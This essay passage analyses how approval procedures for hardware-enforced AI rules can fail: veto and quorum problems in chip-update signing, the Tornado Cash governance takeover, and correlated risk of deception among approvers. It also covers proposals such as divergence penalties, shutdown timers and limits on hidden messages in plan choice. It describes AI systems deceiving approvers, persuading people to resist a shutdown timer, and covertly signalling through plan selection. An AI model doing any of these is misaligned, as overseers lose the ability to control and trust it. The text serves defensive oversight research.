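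*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a simple arrangement for an international agreement:

- Every approver has to sign an update. The approvers are major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer puts their public keys into the chip.
- Each update expires after a period that it specifies, such as three months. The chip then stops working until its owner installs a valid update.
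- If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

If every approver must sign a change to the rules, an adversary that wants to loosen them has to get all the signatures. But any approver can also block a stricter rule, so the one least worried about a risk decides how much protection everyone gets. Adding approvers tends to make this worse. The veto is most dangerous when the chips have a flaw, because a state that secretly found a way to switch off the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign the repair while its rivals stayed bound by the rules.

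Without the provision for extensions, a single refusal could eventually shut down every chip covered by the agreement. But with extensions, a few approvers could join the rest in signing a stricter update, then secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in hidden data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect the update. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could then threaten to withhold an extension to get concessions from the third. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key in secure hardware that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting updates. *International Security Applications* leaves the details to future research.

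States could also vote on updates. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it. If a state has fewer, the others could agree to slow down the chips it relies on most, perhaps to make it share its technology. Major states would therefore probably demand enough votes for a veto before they joined, so the quorum would depend on bargaining power as well as security.

The procedure also has to restrict changes to itself. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures, and that an update could change who approves later ones. Suppose changing a safety rule takes five signatures but changing the list of approvers takes only three. Three approvers could then replace the list with five keys of their own and sign whatever they liked. Wrongly approving one such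 update could give away control permanently.

The obvious protection is a permanent limit on what future updates may do. Dalrymple's original plan for the chips included one, which would have blocked, for instance, updates that made the chips report on their users. Petrie and colleagues concluded that such a limit is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. It would need formal definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of software that nobody could ever update, so the designers would have to get it right the first time. They add that the people with the power to set the rules might not agree to limit that power. This concession matters because a permanent top-level rule is what would make a meta-contract stronger than a vote.

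Petrie and Aarne also discuss a simpler permanent element, basic rules that a chip would return to if its update expired. Those rules might let small groups of chips run anything, and let larger groups run AI models that some authority had irrevocably approved. This would protect users from rule-makers who abused their power. But they note that nobody could fix a security flaw in the basic rules without the users' cooperation. People might also discover, long after the release of an irrevocably approved model, that it was dangerous.

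*International Security Applications* also considers a ratchet under which the rules could only become more permissive. This would reassure users, but whenever an AI system deceived the approvers into loosening a rule, the change would be permanent. If the rules could only become stricter, deception could never permit anything new, but a rule that was too strict would stay that way. A compromise would be to require one signature to tighten a rule and five to loosen it. That seems sensible for AI chips, since a needless restriction usually causes only delay. It would work less well for the hospital pump, because lowering the dose limit in response to a false report could also kill a patient.

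### What a proof can establish about a vote

Petrie and Aarne include a short program for deciding whether to accept an update. It calculates a hash of the new software, a short code that in practice no other software shares, and goes through the signatures on that hash. It ignores signers who aren't on the list and repeat signatures under the same name. Once it has counted k valid signatures, it accepts the update. For a program this simple, someone could quite easily prove:

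the chip installs an update only if it has valid signatures from at least k listed approvers.

Strictly speaking, this is a statement about keys, so a thief with three approvers' keys counts as three approvers. Nothing in the program refers to what the approvers read before they signed or whether it was true.

A meta-contract could also accept a signature only if the approver had received the full text of the change 30 days earlier and passed a test on its contents, and a proof could cover both conditions. But the text might describe the change wrongly, and someone has to write the correct answers to the test. The hardware could establish that the approvers were well informed about whether a change was safe only if it had a correct formal account of whether it was safe, and then it wouldn't need their votes. Omohundro's proposal to formalise voting has the same limit.

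Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and people who hold its tokens vote on changes to its software. *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (The Block, 2023) reports that on 20 May 2023 they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as one they had already passed. The attacker who proposed it had added something that gave them complete control of the voting system. According to Fortune (2023), the attacker took more than $1 million from the system over the following week.

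The attacker then proposed giving control back. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports 517,000 votes in favour and none against. The vote depended on the attacker's willingness to hold it, even though the result seems to show overwhelmingly what the voters wanted.

A better procedure could have helped. A computer can check whether two programs are identical, so a meta-contract could reject any proposal that falsely described an update as identical to the last one. Most claims that matter to approvers, such as "this update makes patients safer," are harder to check because they are about the world rather than the contents of two files.

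### Five approvers and one argument

The Tornado Cash vote failed as a safeguard even though many people could take part, because one false description could mislead all of them. The following arithmetic shows how much this matters, using hypothetical numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose five approvers consider a change that they ought to refuse, and any three signatures are enough to pass it. An adversary misleads each approver with probability 0.01, independently of the others. There are 10 ways to choose three approvers out of five, so the probability that it misleads exactly three is:

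10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

The chance that it misleads four or five adds about 0.00000005. The total probability of a wrong approval is about 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each approver's risk comes from a single argument that misleads all five at once. Each approver is still misled with probability 0.01, but 0.001 of this is shared and only about 0.009 is separate. The probability of a wrong approval is now roughly:

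0.001 + 10 × 0.009³ × 0.991² ≈ 0.001 + 0.000007 ≈ 0.001

This is about 100 times higher, even though no approver has become easier to mislead. If q is the probability for one request, the probability of at least one wrong approval in 1,000 independent requests is:

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of each approver's risk that is common to all five | Signatures needed | One request | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
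| None | 3 of 5 | 0.00001 | 1% |
| One hundredth | 3 of 5 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| One tenth | 3 of 5 | 0.001 | 63% |
| One tenth | 5 of 5 | 0.001 | 63% |

Requiring all five signatures makes almost no difference when a tenth of the risk is shared, because the shared argument already gets all five signatures. It also makes good changes harder to pass. If each approver is absent or wrongly refuses 10% of the time, a good change gets at least three signatures 99% of the time but all five only 59% of the time.

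An organisation would do better to look for whatever its approvers have in common, such as a briefing document, an expert they all consult or an AI assistant. Five approvers who share all their risk are no safer than one, and at Bybit nearly all the risk was shared. An adversary also has good reason to look for a shared cause, so an estimate of the shared risk based on honest mistakes would probably be too low.

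The other way to reduce the total risk is to ask for approval less often. If a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance of a wrong approval is about 1% for 10 requests, compared with 63% for 1,000. This only works if the 10 requests are no more dangerous than the others, and an adversary with just one chance would presumably prepare more carefully.

### Putting people inside the proof

These calculations treat people as something outside the proof that goes wrong with a certain probability. The alternative is to include them in the world model. Nobody can predict how an approver will react to a superintelligence's arguments, but a proof may not need a prediction. It can allow for a set of possible behaviours, H, and require the system to be safe for all of them:

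for every behaviour h in H, if people behave as in h, the system satisfies S in M.

For the pump, H can include every possible pattern of signatures. Suppose the hardware raises the four-hour limit from 50 units to 100 when a supervisor signs, and no further signature can raise it. An engineer could then prove that no patient ever gets more than 100 units in four hours, whatever the supervisor signs. This holds even if an AI system can make the supervisor believe anything, because the proof doesn't depend on the supervisor's judgement. But a patient who needs 200 units in four hours can't have them.

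This is probably the best way to bring people into a proof, but it works by limiting what their consent can do. It can't cover people who can rewrite the specification. If H includes everything those people might do, it includes deleting the dose limit, so nobody can prove that patients are safe. The designer would have to leave some behaviours out of H, for example by assuming that five approvers would never all agree to delete the limit. An adversary could then make that assumption false by deceiving the approvers.

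Dalrymple uses a set of possible behaviours for a different purpose, to remove a system's reasons for influencing people. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes lowering a plan's score the more the world under that plan diverges from the status quo, meaning what would have happened if no powerful AI system had acted. This should discourage plans that seize power or change people's minds. But Dalrymple points out that the penalty alone would give a system a reason to control people so that they behaved as the model predicted.

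To remove that reason, he would have the model treat human decisions with Knightian uncertainty, which means listing the possibilities without giving them probabilities. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bridge. The penalty depends on the worst case, and a changed result counts as a divergence of 1:

| | The town would have voted yes | The town would have voted no | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
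| The system leaves the town alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The system persuades the town to vote yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the model predicted a yes vote, the system could ensure that result without any penalty. If the model allows for either result, leaving the town alone is the only choice that never changes anything. Dalrymple concludes that not interfering is then the most effective way to limit the divergence.

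### Useful plans that also change people

The commenter who had raised AI propaganda with Dalrymple asked how anyone would define "divergence", since almost everything useful a system does also affects people.

Suppose a plan gives clean water to a town of 10,000 people. Fewer children fall ill, their parents miss less work, and the next election may turn out differently. Another plan quietly persuades 500 voters to change sides. If the penalty depends on how many people's lives change, the water plan gets a much larger penalty than the propaganda. To reverse that, somebody would have to specify which influences on people are acceptable. This is close to the problem Dai raised about the man in the fortress.

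A third person replied in the thread, suggesting that AI would by then have automated most of science and the economy, so plans might not need people's willing help and would have little use for propaganda. This is a reason to expect less propaganda, but it doesn't explain how the penalty would distinguish between the two plans.

Dalrymple's response to such difficulties is that his design should fail safely. Writing elsewhere as davidad, he said the most likely failure was paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing. He also told a reader who doubted that the verification could work that the plan would never leave the box if the calculated limits on risk weren't tight enough. So if the penalty is too strict, the town gets no water plan and no one gets any propaganda.

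That is a good answer for a system people are prepared to leave idle. If they have spent years building it and children in the town are still falling ill, they will want to reduce the penalty until the system produces something. They would then have to judge how much influence on people is safe, which they can't determine from the penalty or the proof.

### Shutdown timers

*A list of core AI safety problems* also recommends a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. A system that could score higher by staying on has a reason to stop people from pressing a button. With Dalrymple's timer, nothing that happens after the time runs out affects the score, so the system gains nothing from persuading people to let it continue. It also gains less from seizing power, because power can only raise its score before the deadline.

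One reader asked what would prevent a system from convincing people that it was wrong to respect the timer. Dalrymple replied that the system would have no reason to do so unless training had given it goals that differed from its score, and that the formal verification is meant to rule this out.

The timer is meant to let people change course between runs. Dalrymple adds the condition that the specification of catastrophe must be good enough to keep most people "physically and mentally intact". The physical part is relatively easy to specify because it mostly depends on who is alive and well, but nobody has a formal definition of being mentally intact.

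Suppose that when the first run ends, 90% of people say they are delighted and want the next one to last ten times as long. The run may have gone very well, or it may have changed what they want. The timer stops the system in both cases, so people can't tell from the timer which happened. They could look for evidence by keeping some approvers out of contact with the system and its effects, then comparing those approvers' opinions with everyone else's. But those approvers would know less about what the run had achieved, so a disagreement would not prove that anyone had been manipulated.

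Dalrymple confirmed that he intended the protection to be temporary. A commenter inferred that, while it lasted, the system would have to stop other powerful AI systems unless human experts had approved them with a cryptographic key. So even this plan seems likely to depend on the people who give that approval.

### Delays, separate teams and limits on communication

The simplest precaution is to make approvers wait, since the effect of AI persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials had mostly faded months later. A procedure could require approvers to sign twice, six months apart, without hearing from the system in between. Nobody has tested whether professionals who signed once would refuse the second time, and some might sign again to avoid admitting a mistake. A delay also gives outsiders time to examine the proposal. If somebody had compared the two upgrades in the Tornado Cash case,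 that might have saved it.

Delaying rule changes leaves known flaws open for longer. *International Security Applications* suggests that the first updates for AI chips might last only a month, so that people can quickly repair any bugs. But shorter lifetimes require more approvals. Renewing the rules every three months for ten years takes 40 approvals, and if each has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 4%. The procedure could instead let repairs through at once and delay changes that loosen the rules, but an adversary would then try to present its change as a repair.

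Separate drafting teams deal more directly with shared causes. Two teams could write the same change without contact, using different records and different AI assistants. The hardware could then allow only actions that satisfy both versions, so an adversary would have to get the same gap into both. The combined rules would sometimes be too strict, because they would include every unnecessary prohibition from either team, and drafting would cost about twice as much.

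Complete separation is unrealistic, because both teams would read the same scientific papers and their assistants might have learned from much the same text. But partial separation is still worthwhile. In the earlier example, reducing the shared part of the risk from a tenth to a hundredth lowered the chance of a wrong approval over 1,000 requests from 63% to 10%, a far larger reduction than two extra signatures achieved.

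An organisation can also limit what a system may say to approvers, since limits on length and speed removed the AI systems' advantage over coached debaters in those trials. Dalrymple would go much further and accept only a plan and a proof from the system. Since a plan could contain a hidden message, he would also limit and penalise its complexity.

Even the choice between plans can carry information. A system that chooses freely among 1,024 equally acceptable plans can send 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but it sends nothing if a random device makes the choice. Dalrymple, commenting as davidad, later proposed keeping the system's behaviour close to the average of all correct behaviours and calculating an upper limit on the information it could send. He said he hadn't worked out all the details.

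An answer limited to ten bits is too short to contain an argument, but it can still be a lie, which needs only one bit. If an approver asks whether a change permits anything the old rule forbade, a false "no" could be enough to get a harmful change approved. Approvers should therefore accept only answers they can check, such as a proof that the new rule is at least as strict as the old one, or an example of something it would newly permit. The drawback is that honest approvers would lose explanations that might have helped them.

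These limits apply only to the system the organisation controls, so they do not stop an outsider from submitting a misleading proposal, as the Tornado Cash attacker did.
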